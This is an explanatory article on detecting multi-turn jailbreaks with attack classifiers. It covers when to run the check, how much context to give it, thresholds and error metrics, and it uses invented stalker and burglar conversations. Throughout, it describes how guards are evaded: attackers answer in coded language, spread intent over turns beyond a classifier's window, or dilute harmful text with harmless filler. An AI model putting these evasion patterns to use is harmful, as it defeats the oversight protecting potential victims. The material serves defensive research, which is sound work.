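# Detecting attacks in multi-turn conversations: when to run a classifier on part of a dialogue

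## Conversations, turns and attack classifiers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model that its developers have trained to refuse certain requests. People regularly try to get around that training, and these attempts are called jailbreaks. Many companies therefore add a second, usually smaller model, called an attack classifier, that scores the text of a conversation for signs of a jailbreak. Papers and product pages also call it a guard or a guardrail. Because a conversation arrives one message at a time, the operator has to decide when to run the classifier, how much of the conversation to give it, and how high a score must be before the system intervenes.

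In an invented conversation of five messages, a man writes that his former girlfriend has moved and blocked his number, and asks how people get over a breakup. The assistant gives some advice. He then mentions that a friend let slip that she now lives on Mill Road and leaves for work early, and asks whether it would be wrong to send her a letter. The assistant suggests leaving her alone. His last message is "Which cafés on Mill Road open before seven?"

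On its own, the last message is a question from someone who wants coffee. After the other four messages, it looks more like a man choosing where to wait for a woman who has cut off contact with him, and an assistant whose rules forbid helping a stalker probably shouldn't answer with a list. This isn't proof, since he may catch an early train nearby. But nearly all the evidence is in his first two messages, which a classifier doesn't see if it reads only the last message.

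### What goes in and what comes out

Each message, from either side, is a turn. A classifier takes as input one turn, a few recent turns, or the whole conversation so far. It usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, though some classifiers output a label instead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes a guard that takes a written safety policy and the dialogue, and labels the latest message or reply "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The middle label covers content that one service would allow and another would not, and the operator decides whether to treat it as safe or unsafe.

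### Before, during and after the reply

The earliest moment to run a classifier is before the assistant replies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes such a classifier, which scores only the user's request, so a system can block the request before the main model starts processing it. But harm sometimes appears only in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary question about pesticide toxicity whose answer becomes a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

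Their own classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, runs while the assistant is writing and rescores the reply at each new token, which is a word or piece of a word. This is difficult because an unfinished sentence may not show whether the reply will be harmful. Lenin and colleagues point out that "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" may open a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Scoring a live reply therefore adds two timing errors to the usual misses and false alarms. The system can cut off a reply that would have stayed harmless, or cut off a harmful one after the user has already read the harmful part.

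A classifier that checks the finished reply runs last and has the most text to work with. The operator can make the user wait for the result before seeing the reply, or show the reply immediately and accept that the result may come too late. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, found that the same detection model consistently added more delay when it ran after the reply than when it ran before. The delay hardly matters to someone auditing past conversations.

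Moving the check later does not help with the Mill Road conversation, though. The reply would be a list of cafés with their opening hours, which is harmless from the first token to the last, and only the earlier turns make it suspicious. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a related problem with a system that used separate classifiers for requests and replies. Attackers got the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the request first and then the reply, as it appears, in the context of the conversation. People Anthropic had recruited to attack the systems found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is roughly half the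 old one, but two is a small count, and the new classifier was also a larger model than the reply classifier it replaced, so the added context may not explain all of the improvement.

### Running a check and raising an alarm

People use "triggering" a classifier to mean either running it on a fragment, which is a check, or acting on its score when that score reaches a threshold, which is an alarm.

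Cunningham and colleagues describe a design in which a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange. A high score only sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier, whose score can stop the reply. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. A company could not refuse 10% of its users' messages, but it can check them twice. In a trial, the finished system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. For comparison, Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

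HaloGuard 2.0 only supplies the alarm, and the application around it decides what to do next. The application may stop the reply, replace the rest with something safe, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer. The alarm rule can also be more complex than a single cutoff. HaloGuard 2.0 raises an alarm if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, so a very short harmful answer can trigger it but a single middling score cannot.

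Both kinds of triggering are choices about timing. Suppose the operator of the Mill Road chatbot saves money by running the classifier only at every fourth turn. It runs at turns 4 and 8, so the chatbot answers the café question at turn 5 before the classifier has scored it. If the operator runs the classifier at every turn but requires near certainty to raise an alarm, the classifier scores the question in time but never raises the alarm.

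### Notation

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, set out a notation that fits all of this. A conversation is a sequence of turns $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, where $T$ is the number of turns. The prefix up to turn $t$ is everything from $x_1$ to $x_t$. The score $p_t$ is the classifier's estimate, from that prefix, of the probability that the conversation is an attack. With a threshold $\tau$ (the Greek letter tau), the alarm time is the first turn at which the score reaches the threshold:

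$$\hat{t} = \min\{t : p_t \ge \tau\}$$

If the score never reaches the threshold, $\hat{t}$ is infinite by convention. If the system skips the check at some turn, that turn has no $p_t$ and cannot trigger an alarm.

Suppose the five prefixes of the invented Mill Road conversation score 0.05, 0.05, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.80. With $\tau = 0.5$ the alarm time is 5, just before the assistant would have listed the cafés. With $\tau = 0.3$ it is 3, but at that point the man has only asked about a letter, which many harmless people do. With $\tau = 0.9$ the alarm time is infinite. A classifier that received only $x_5$ might score it 0.02, which is below any sensible threshold.

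### Counting the errors

Counting a classifier's errors requires first deciding which conversations are attacks, and Hu and colleagues note that datasets differ on this. Some count any malicious attempt, while others count only attempts that got harmful content out of the assistant. If the man on Mill Road is a stalker and the assistant refuses him at turn 6, his conversation is an attack under the first definition and safe under the second.

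Suppose that is settled, and that an operator has 100 conversations, 20 of them attacks. The classifier scores every prefix. The table groups the conversations into bands by their highest score, because that score determines whether a conversation triggers an alarm. The three columns on the right show the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Highest score reached | Attacks | Innocent | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
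|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 83% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 3 | 16 | 95% | 30% | 44% |
| under 0.2 | 1 | 56 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, that is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent conversations that raise an alarm, here 8 of 80, or 10%. One can also compute it per turn, which gives a different number, so a false positive rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts conversations or turns. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Many papers combine precision and recall into one figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum (here 0.73).

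Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises recall from 50% to 80% and the false positive rate from 2.5% to 10%. The two rates always move in the same direction, because at a lower threshold the classifier still raises every alarm it raised at the higher one and can only add more. Precision usually falls, as it does here. It also depends heavily on how common attacks are, and in this example they make up one conversation in five, far more than an ordinary service should expect.

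AUC measures a classifier's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent conversation, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one attack and one innocent conversation. If two conversations in the same band count as tied, the attack scores higher in 1,460 pairs, including ties as half, so the AUC is about 0.91. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

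Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler tested their classifier on 14,038 conversations and reported a recall of 92.1%, a precision of 95.9%, a false positive rate of 2.8% per conversation and an AUC of 0.987. The classifier checked each conversation once, using everything up to the last user message. The results therefore measure how well it separates attacks from benign conversations when it has nearly all the text, but not how soon it could have done so. Zscaler also assembled the test set, and about 42% of the conversations in it are attacks.

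The right threshold also depends on whose rules one is enforcing. With the largest Qwen3Guard model, counting "controversial" as unsafe gives an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) on a test set called Aegis, and counting it as safe gives 76.0. The order reverses on OpenAI's moderation test set, with 68.8 for unsafe and 81.3 for safe, because the people who labelled Aegis were stricter.

### Attacks spread over several turns

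A multi-turn attack spreads its purpose across the conversation, so no single turn has to reveal it. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes the malicious intent as residing "in no single message". Some attackers start with something innocent and escalate slowly, others break a request into pieces that look unrelated, and others wrap it in a story or a professional pretext. People write these attacks by hand as well as with software. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites a collection of 537 such conversations written by humans. The conversations in the Zscaler test, including innocent ones, average about nine turns, and the longest has 102. Some of the attacks in that test consist of one hostile message late in an otherwise ordinary chat, and a classifier that reads messages one at a time has a fair chance of catching those.

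There were decent reasons for checking each message alone. Researchers first studied attacks that came in a single message, and as recently as 2025 Wang and colleagues called research on single-turn attacks mature and studies of multi-turn ones relatively scarce. A classifier that stores nothing between messages is also simpler to build and run. The survey describes guardrails that follow a whole session as more complex and more computationally demanding.

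Classifying a long conversation takes a lot of computation because a standard language model compares every token with every other token in the input, so the work grows with the square of the length. Hu and colleagues work through a conversation of 24 turns at 256 tokens each. Read in one piece, it has 6,144 tokens and needs about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model. Read as 24 separate messages, it needs about 1.6 million, a 24th as many. A classifier that starts from scratch on the whole conversation so far at every new turn needs about 320 million in total. Engineers can avoid much of this work by storing and reusing earlier computations, which is how Cunningham and colleagues keep their exchange classifier's computation manageable. Still, classifying one message at a time was the easy choice for a company that wanted a verdict in a few milliseconds.

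It is hard to tell how many attacks classifiers miss because they read each message in isolation. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ten classifiers on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 innocent conversations. One Qwen3Guard model had a recall of 95% on a standard set of single-message requests and 36% on the multi-turn attacks, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 went from 86% to 42%. But a much smaller Meta classifier did slightly better on the multi-turn set than on the single-message one (60% against 50%), and the two sets differ in more than the number of turns. The comparison also comes from a company, Highflame, whose own product ranked first. The larger guards' scores match the paper's results for a version of the test in which they read the last five turns, so a lack of context can't fully explain the drop. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had similarly found that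 X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack that adapts to the model's answers, succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of three guardrails that take the dialogue history into account.

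## What a fragment can and cannot show about intent

Giving a classifier more of the conversation helps only if attackers' conversations already differ from everyone else's, and early on they may not. Suppose 1,000 people open a chat by asking how a locksmith gets into a house when the owner has lost the key. Two are burglars who will later ask for help with a break-in, which the assistant's rules forbid. The other 998 are locked out or curious.

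Forty of the conversations are still identical at turn 4, because those users all asked whether the door would show marks. Both burglars are among the 40, but most of the others are tenants thinking about their deposits. At turn 6, only four conversations are still identical, because those users all mentioned that the owner is away until Sunday. Two of these users are the burglars, and the other two are house-sitters who have locked themselves out.

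### The best possible score

A classifier gives the same score to the same text, so when it runs on the opening of a conversation, it flags either every conversation with that opening or none of them.

| Turn | Conversations with this prefix | Attacks | Best possible score | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 499 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 19 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1 |

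The best possible score is the share of attacks among the conversations with that prefix. To see why, let $n$ conversations share a prefix, let $a$ of them be attacks, and let $p$ be the score they all receive. If the error on each conversation is the squared distance between the score and the truth (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise), the total error is

$$a(1-p)^2 + (n-a)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = a/n$. More training can't improve on that. Within each group the AUC is exactly 0.5, because every attack ties with every innocent conversation. Randomness doesn't help either. A classifier that raised an alarm on a random tenth of the 1,000 openings would stop about 100 innocent people and catch 0.2 burglars on average, which is still 499 to 1.

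Whether 19 false alarms per attack is too many depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. An operator who thinks a missed attack is as bad as 50 false alarms should do nothing at turn 1, but for that operator an alarm at turn 4 is better than none. Waiting until turn 6 would be better still if the assistant has given the burglars nothing useful by then.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove a related result about defences that read only the latest message. They call a message ambiguous if it looks harmless on its own, but answering it helps an innocent user after one history and completes something harmful after another. If such a message exists, a defence that sees only that message can guarantee it never completes the harm only by refusing the message every time, even when an innocent user sends it. The result extends to any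 fixed window of recent messages, because the turn that reveals the user's intent may lie outside it.

This theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not apply to a defence that tolerates occasional failures. It also covers a more hopeful situation than the locksmith example. A classifier can resolve the ambiguity in the café question on Mill Road by reading the earlier turns. In the locksmith example, the four users have written the same things from the start through turn 6, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by reading earlier turns.

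### Cats, cattle and the case for waiting

Researchers who study time series, such as heart traces and movement recordings, have argued about this for years. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, called it the prefix problem. A system trained to recognise the spoken words "cat" and "dog" as early as possible will raise an alarm partway through "cattle" and "dogmatic". They argued that retracting the alarm when the rest of the word arrives doesn't help, because the purpose of an early alarm is to act on it immediately, and that a system that waits until the word is certain is doing ordinary classification.

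In *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021), Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues replied that a system trained on ambiguous examples learns to wait after the word "cat". They argued that the goal is to minimize the combined harm from errors and delay, and that the system should wait when delay does little harm.

Both sides can accept the locksmith table. They disagree about whether waiting leaves enough time to act, and whether the training data include harmless conversations that start like attacks. Wu and colleagues complained that the standard datasets contain only neatly trimmed examples of the classes of interest, and the same complaint applies to chat. A classifier learns to wait on the locksmith question only if its training data include many innocent people who asked it. But retracting an alarm is somewhat easier for a chatbot than Wu and colleagues allowed. If the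 alarm only sends the conversation to a second classifier, the system can withdraw the alarm before the user notices anything.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows how a test can make early detection look easier than it is. The test used 500 synthetic attacks, all built from one five-turn template. A fast decision-tree classifier flagged every attack, typically by turn 2, because it could recognise the template's wording. A second simple classifier caught 96% of them only at turn 5, where the harmful request appeared in plain words. The test included no innocent conversations with the same opening phrasing, so the early alarms are weak evidence that the first classifier had detected intent.

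### How alike real openings are

In real traffic, few conversations match word for word beyond the first message or two, so most groups of identical prefixes contain only one conversation, and the share of attacks in each of those groups is either 0 or 100%. The classifier must still score a new prefix by its resemblance to others, because that exact text wasn't in its training data. But small differences in how people write may carry some evidence of intent, which would make the limit on what a fragment can show somewhat less strict.

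*PsychoPass* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared simple classifiers that use geometric features of a conversation with Llama Guard 4, which judges the content. The better geometric classifier had an AUC of 0.697 with six turns, 0.668 with five and 0.648 with four. Llama Guard 4 had 0.575 with six turns and 0.522 with five, which is close to guessing. So something in the first four turns separated the attackers from the others, but not by much. At four turns, the geometric classifier caught 60% of attacks and raised about two false alarms for each attack it caught. The signal could also be a quirk of how the attacks in that dataset were written, as it was with the template.

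A user's account history may be stronger evidence of intent than the style of their messages. Suppose that 10 of the 40 people at turn 4 have had a request refused before, and that both burglars are among the 10. Using that record raises the best score for this smaller group from 5% to 20% and reduces the false alarms from 19 per attack to 4. The eight innocent people in the group are then under suspicion partly because of an earlier request. The operator still cannot distinguish between people who have the same words and the same record but different intentions.

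### Attempts and successes

All of this assumes that conversations have already been labeled as attacks or not, and datasets differ on whether a failed attempt counts. In the training data that Hu and colleagues assembled at Zscaler, a conversation is a jailbreak only if the user's manipulation got the assistant to produce harmful content.

If the assistant refuses one of the two burglars, the share of attacks among the four conversations at turn 6 drops from 50% to 25% under that rule, although the users and their plans are the same. A classifier trained on such labels partly learns when the assistant complies, and the labels go out of date when the developer improves the assistant. Zscaler's classifier also stops at the last user message, so it may sometimes not read the reply that determined the label.

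A "negative" label can be just as misleading. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) warns that the negative class of one test set, meant for studying risk that builds up over several turns, contains many direct, single-message attacks. An alarm on one of those attacks is correct, so the alarm rate on that class does not measure how often innocent users are flagged.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives each conversation separate labels for intent and content, which avoids having to choose between them. The intent label records an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records harmful material anywhere in the conversation.

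| Intent | Content | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The user tried and the model refused |
| No | Yes | An innocent request brought up harmful material, perhaps from a retrieved document |
| Yes | Yes | The user tried, and harmful material appeared |
| No | No | An ordinary conversation, which may include safe discussion of the topic |

Berlin and Swanda of Cisco suggest that the operator of a consumer chatbot may only want to block harmful content, while a company's security team may want a record of every attempt, including those the model refused, so that it can investigate repeat offenders.

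Berlin and Swanda also wrote detailed rules for each category of harm (the harassment rules run to more than 300 lines) and asked several language models to apply them to real ChatGPT conversations. On harassment intent, disagreements between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 22.9 per 1,000 conversations under a one-paragraph definition to 0.4 under the long rules. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times across all categories and both labels. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these disagreements by hand. In most, the rules supported either answer, and a person could settle the case only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of the user. Similarly, to judge the four conversations in the locksmith table at turn 6, a reader needs to know how common burglars are, which the text doesn't include.

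Another option is to let labellers abstain when there is too little context. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) describes labelling instructions that require this and forbid guessing at the eventual harm. Labellers also record whether a speaker endorses, rejects, reports or only imagines the thing in question, or whether this is unclear. A classifier trained only on a yes-or-no label for the whole conversation gets none of this information.

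### Labels copied onto early turns

Most datasets have one label per conversation, but a classifier that runs at every turn needs labeled prefixes for training. The usual solution, described in the review *Approaches and Applications of Early Classification of Time Series* (2020), is to give each prefix the label of the whole sequence. If the man on Mill Road is a stalker, his question about getting over a breakup becomes a training example of an attack.

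Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, call copying a conversation's label onto every prefix "statistically valid", and the locksmith example shows why. The training data would contain 1,000 copies of the opening question, two of them labelled as attacks, and the score with the smallest error would be 0.2%, which is correct. The score becomes wrong when the proportion of attacks in the training data doesn't match real traffic. If the person building the dataset keeps both attacks but only two of the 998 innocent conversations, the classifier learns to score the opening question at 50%. Attack datasets are often balanced this way. Zscaler's training set is 49% attacks, although Hu and colleagues train on whole conversations and so don't copy the label onto every prefix.

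Baidya and colleagues also object that the evidence tends to be sparse and late. They studied failures rather than attacks, in customer support, appointment booking, requests for charity donations and two kinds of AI agent task. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns, depending on the dataset, were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came on average between 59% and 84% of the way through. Most turns that receive a copied label therefore give a model little to learn from. The researchers then trained a model to estimate how much each turn contributed, still using only the final outcomes. Its best accuracy on customer support was 81.3%, against 69.5% for a model trained on copied labels. On one of the agent tasks, accuracy rose only from 92.5% to 94.6%. Attacks may differ from these failures because attackers may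 deliberately hide their purpose, but that is a guess until someone repeats the measurement on attacks.

Labelling each turn separately is also difficult. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, explains that marking every step of a malicious task as harmful makes it hard to learn when to intervene, while marking the preparation as benign understates the danger. Its labels mark only the steps that carry out the attack or are harmful in themselves, and a second set of labels accounts for harmful steps still to come.

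*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) instead uses a language model to pick out, from a finished conversation, the earlier turns whose information the user later reused or combined to reach the harmful goal. Turns that merely look risky don't count. This method identifies the turns that mattered, but with hindsight. It would label the question about marks on the door in the burglars' conversations but not in the tenants', while a classifier reading the conversations live could not tell them apart at turn 4.

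### Messages that context clears

Earlier turns can also show that an alarming message is innocent. "How do I kill the children without killing the parent?" is horrifying on its own, but it is a routine question after four turns about a program that starts other programs, called child processes. A classifier that reads only the last message may well stop the programmer from getting an answer.

Harmless users sometimes send an alarming message and explain it only later. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested conversations in which a harmless user opens with something that looks harmful and then makes the purpose clear. Each further message that revealed the user's intent added 10.3% of "utility", the study's measure of how much useful help the user received. But the first reply still strongly influenced how helpful the model was by the end, and models that refused outright at the start ended up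 no safer. These results concern assistants, but they are also relevant to alarms, because an alarm that ends the conversation at the first message gives the user no chance to explain.

Attackers also explain themselves. About half of the attack conversations in Zscaler's training data give the request a respectable purpose, such as journalism, scholarship or fiction. A stated purpose is easy to type, so it should count for less than several turns of working through an actual bug. Even those turns are imperfect evidence, since a patient attacker could paste in a bug.

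Research on online abuse has measured how often context changes a human reader's judgement. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) gave 250 Wikipedia discussion comments to two groups of annotators, only one of which saw the context. With context, the label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to harmless. A larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), collected ratings of 10,000 posts with and without the post each was replying to. Most often the score did not change, and when it did, context usually made the post seem less toxic.

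*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that 12% of the labels on 1,070 tweets changed when annotators saw up to five earlier tweets. Some of those changes were annotators' mistakes, and in 31% of cases the context didn't seem to matter. In its review of earlier work, *Graphically Speaking* (2025) cites a re-annotation of 8,000 tweets in which context reduced the share labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. The two sets of figures may describe the same tweets, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

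These percentages probably understate how much context matters for multi-turn attacks. An insult is usually recognizable from the message that contains it, but someone who spreads an attack over several turns is trying to make each message look ordinary. None of the four annotator studies covered attacks on chatbots.

### MindGuard

Both problems arise daily for a mental-health chatbot, since "I'm drowning in work" is harmless and a quiet remark about Friday may not be. Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026), in *MindGuard*, built classifiers for this setting at the company Sword Health. Each one reads the conversation so far and labels the latest user message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. The classifiers detect risk rather than attacks. A person who mentions suicide isn't trying to make the chatbot break its rules, and the right response to an alarm is to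 help them, which a refusal could fail to do.

For the test data, ten licensed psychologists played patients in conversations with a clinician chatbot. Three other psychologists then labelled every user message, seeing the earlier conversation but not the chatbot's next reply. This produced 1,134 labelled messages in 67 conversations. Only 42 messages (3.7%) were risky, though about a quarter of the conversations contained at least one. The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of messages, but raw agreement tends to be high when 96% of messages are safe. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57.

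The training data came from language models playing both patient and clinician. GLM-4.6, which played the patient, also labelled each user message after reading all the user's messages in the conversation. It was told that a message can be safe again after a risky one, for example if the user withdraws a threat, so one risky message doesn't make every later message risky. But some labels may depend on later messages that the classifier won't have when it runs.

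The table compares the larger MindGuard model with two general-purpose guards, which received the same risk categories in their instructions. The false positive rate is per message. The last two columns count errors in each model's own verdicts, with no threshold adjustment.

| Classifier | AUC | False positive rate at 90% recall | Risky messages missed, of 42 | False alarms, of 1,092 safe messages |
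|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 21 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 12 | 17 |

Going by each model's own verdicts, Llama Guard misses half of the 42 risky messages and MindGuard misses five. Much of that gap comes from the models' different thresholds, since Llama Guard also raises about a third as many false alarms as MindGuard. At equal recall, MindGuard raises roughly half as many false alarms as Llama Guard. That would matter to a clinic that has to follow up every alarm, though the exact ratio is uncertain with so few risky messages.

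Farinhas and colleagues also ran 725 simulated conversations in which a language model playing a patient introduces a crisis partway through. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist, adding the smaller MindGuard model cut the share of conversations in which the system carried on as normal from 25.1% to 7.6%. GLM-4.6 had also labelled MindGuard's training data and judged the outcomes of this test, so the classifier and the judge may make the same mistakes.

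Every guard in the comparison received the conversation history, and Farinhas and colleagues did not repeat the test without it. We therefore can't tell how many of the 37 risky messages that MindGuard 8B caught it would have missed if it had read each one alone.

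## How much of the conversation the classifier should read

At each check, the operator can give the classifier the latest turn, a window of recent turns, or the full history. If the check runs at turn $t$ and the window holds $W$ turns, the classifier reads

$$x_{\max(1,\,t-W+1)},\ \dots,\ x_t$$

The classifier reads only the latest turn when $W = 1$, and the full history (the prefix) when $W \ge t$. The "max" matters only at the start of a conversation, when there are fewer than $W$ turns to read.

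In the Mill Road conversation, a classifier that reads only turn 5 receives a question about cafés. A three-turn window adds that a woman lives on Mill Road and leaves for work early, and that the man wonders whether to write to her, but not that she has blocked his number. If he had asked ten questions about train times before the one about cafés, the window would contain only questions about trains and cafés. The full history would still include the two messages that matter, but they would be a small part of it.

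Papers measure the window size $W$ differently. If $W$ counts only the user's messages, a window of two covers the man's last two messages. If $W$ also counts the assistant's messages, the same window covers his last message and the assistant's advice before it.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) shows the weakness of reading only the latest turn. It followed simulated attackers who kept going after a refusal, some to a depth of 101. As the conversations went on, Llama Guard rated more of the attackers' messages as safe, yet the assistants gave fewer safe replies. Some of the messages rated safe may have pursued the harmful goal through indirect wording or references to earlier turns. The paper doesn't present accumulated context as the only cause.

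A theorem by La Malfa and colleagues implies that a longer window doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can spread the attack over more turns than the window holds. This seems to favour giving the classifier the full history, though the extra text can do harm.

### Dilution

Harmless text can hide an attack from a classifier even when the classifier reads every word. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard classifiers on short passages, already labelled safe or unsafe, that were surrounded by neutral Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average recall on the unsafe passages fell from 76% to 25%. Average accuracy on the safe passages barely changed, so the extra text mostly caused misses rather than false alarms.

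To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so length accounts for some of the drop. Most of it comes from the harmless text, an effect called dilution.

They also measured attention in six of the guards, meaning the weight a model gives each part of the input when it produces its verdict. These weights add up to one. In the longest inputs, the weight on the unsafe passage was between a third and a fifth of what it was in the shortest, and the difference went to the surrounding text. Removing the surrounding text raised recall from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equally short piece of random filler instead lowered recall to 24%, so the improvement didn't come from shortening the input.

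Wikipedia text is unlike ordinary chat, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Average recall across the six guards was 69% at 250 words, 44% at 2,000 and 27% at 32,000. The 2,000-word result matters most for ordinary chat, because conversations in Zscaler's test set average about 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Near that length, the guards had already lost about a third of their recall.

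*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested how well language models pick out harmful sentences and found a similar effect. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision.

One remedy is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece separately, and raise an alarm if any piece looks unsafe. With WildChat filler, this raised the six guards' average F1 from 47 to 71 (out of 100). It works because the test hides one complete harmful passage in unrelated text, so one of the pieces usually contains most of that passage. The locksmith example has no such passage, since the burglars' purpose only becomes clear from several questions together.

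Classifiers can also dilute evidence when they combine turns. If a classifier gives one turn out of ten a score of 0.9 and the others 0.1, the average is 0.18, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.9. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their classifier that averages the turns' numerical representations. It had a recall of 75.6% and a false positive rate of 4.6%, compared with 92.1% and 2.8% for the full classifier, which learns how much weight to give each turn. Both versions read the same text, so the difference comes from how they combined the turns.

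### Scoring a conversation by its gradient

Omar Sheta and colleagues at the University of Louisville compared window sizes in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. Their score comes from GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a user's message with the reply "Sure", as if the model had agreed to help, and measures how well the model predicts that reply. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect that measurement.

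Unsafe prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, at least for a small set of parameters that matter for safety. GradSafe averages the gradients of known unsafe prompts to get a reference direction $g$. The score of a new text $x$ is the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the reference:

$$S(x) = \cos(\nabla L(x),\, g)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the model's prediction error on "Sure" after reading $x$, and $\nabla L(x)$ is its gradient. A score near 1 means the two directions almost match, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The calculation requires access to the model's parameters but not a reply, so it can run before the assistant answers.

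To apply this to conversations, Sheta and colleagues drop the assistant's turns and slide a window over the user's messages $h_1, \dots, h_m$. The conversation's score is the highest score of any window:

$$S_W = \max_{1 \le t \le m} S(h_{\max(1,\,t-W+1)}, \dots, h_t)$$

Their full-history version joins all the user's messages and scores them once.

The main test used the 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 WildChat conversations with the same mix of lengths. Sheta and colleagues ran it on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and built a separate reference direction for each. They also tested automated attacks on the Llama model. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

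| Input | Human-written attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen | Automated attacks, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user turn | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 2 user turns | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 3 user turns | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 7 user turns | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Full history | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

On Llama, the classifier did worse when it read more of the conversation. With the threshold set to flag 10% of innocent conversations, it caught 51% of the human-written attacks when reading single turns and 32% when reading the full history. Reading single turns also worked better than reading windows of three or seven turns for all six attack tactics with enough examples to compare.

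Neither of those operating points is good enough for a real service, because flagging one innocent conversation in ten is too many. The measured false positive rates may be slightly too high, though, since some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates.

### Does dilution explain the result?

Sheta and colleagues attribute the Llama result to dilution, in which each harmless message in the window adds to the gradient and pulls the total away from the unsafe direction. If so, the full history should do worst where there is the most harmless text, and it does. In conversations with at least seven user turns, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.86 for single turns.

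Sheta and colleagues tried three ways of subtracting the contribution of harmless messages, with a window of three turns, and all of them lowered the AUC, from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. They concluded that the subtraction also removed some of the unsafe signal. This suggests that the context and the attack are harder to separate than they would be if harmless messages only added noise.

On Qwen, the full history had the highest AUC, the reverse of the order on Llama, so Sheta and colleagues say their explanation doesn't extend to Qwen. But the reversal isn't good evidence for reading the full history, because the 95% confidence intervals for single turns (0.53 to 0.59) and the full history (0.57 to 0.62) overlap. At a 10% false positive rate, reading the full history also caught 9.7% of attacks, about what random flagging would catch, while reading single turns caught 14.5%. There may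 have been too little signal on Qwen for harmless text to dilute.

### Automated attacks that score below innocent conversations

For the automated attacks, Sheta and colleagues used software that starts with innocuous questions and escalates. They gave it 200 harmful goals. It succeeded on 149, and the other 51 runs stopped with a technical error. They based their conclusions on the 149 successes because the only text left from each failed run was the original goal, a single blunt request that is much easier to detect.

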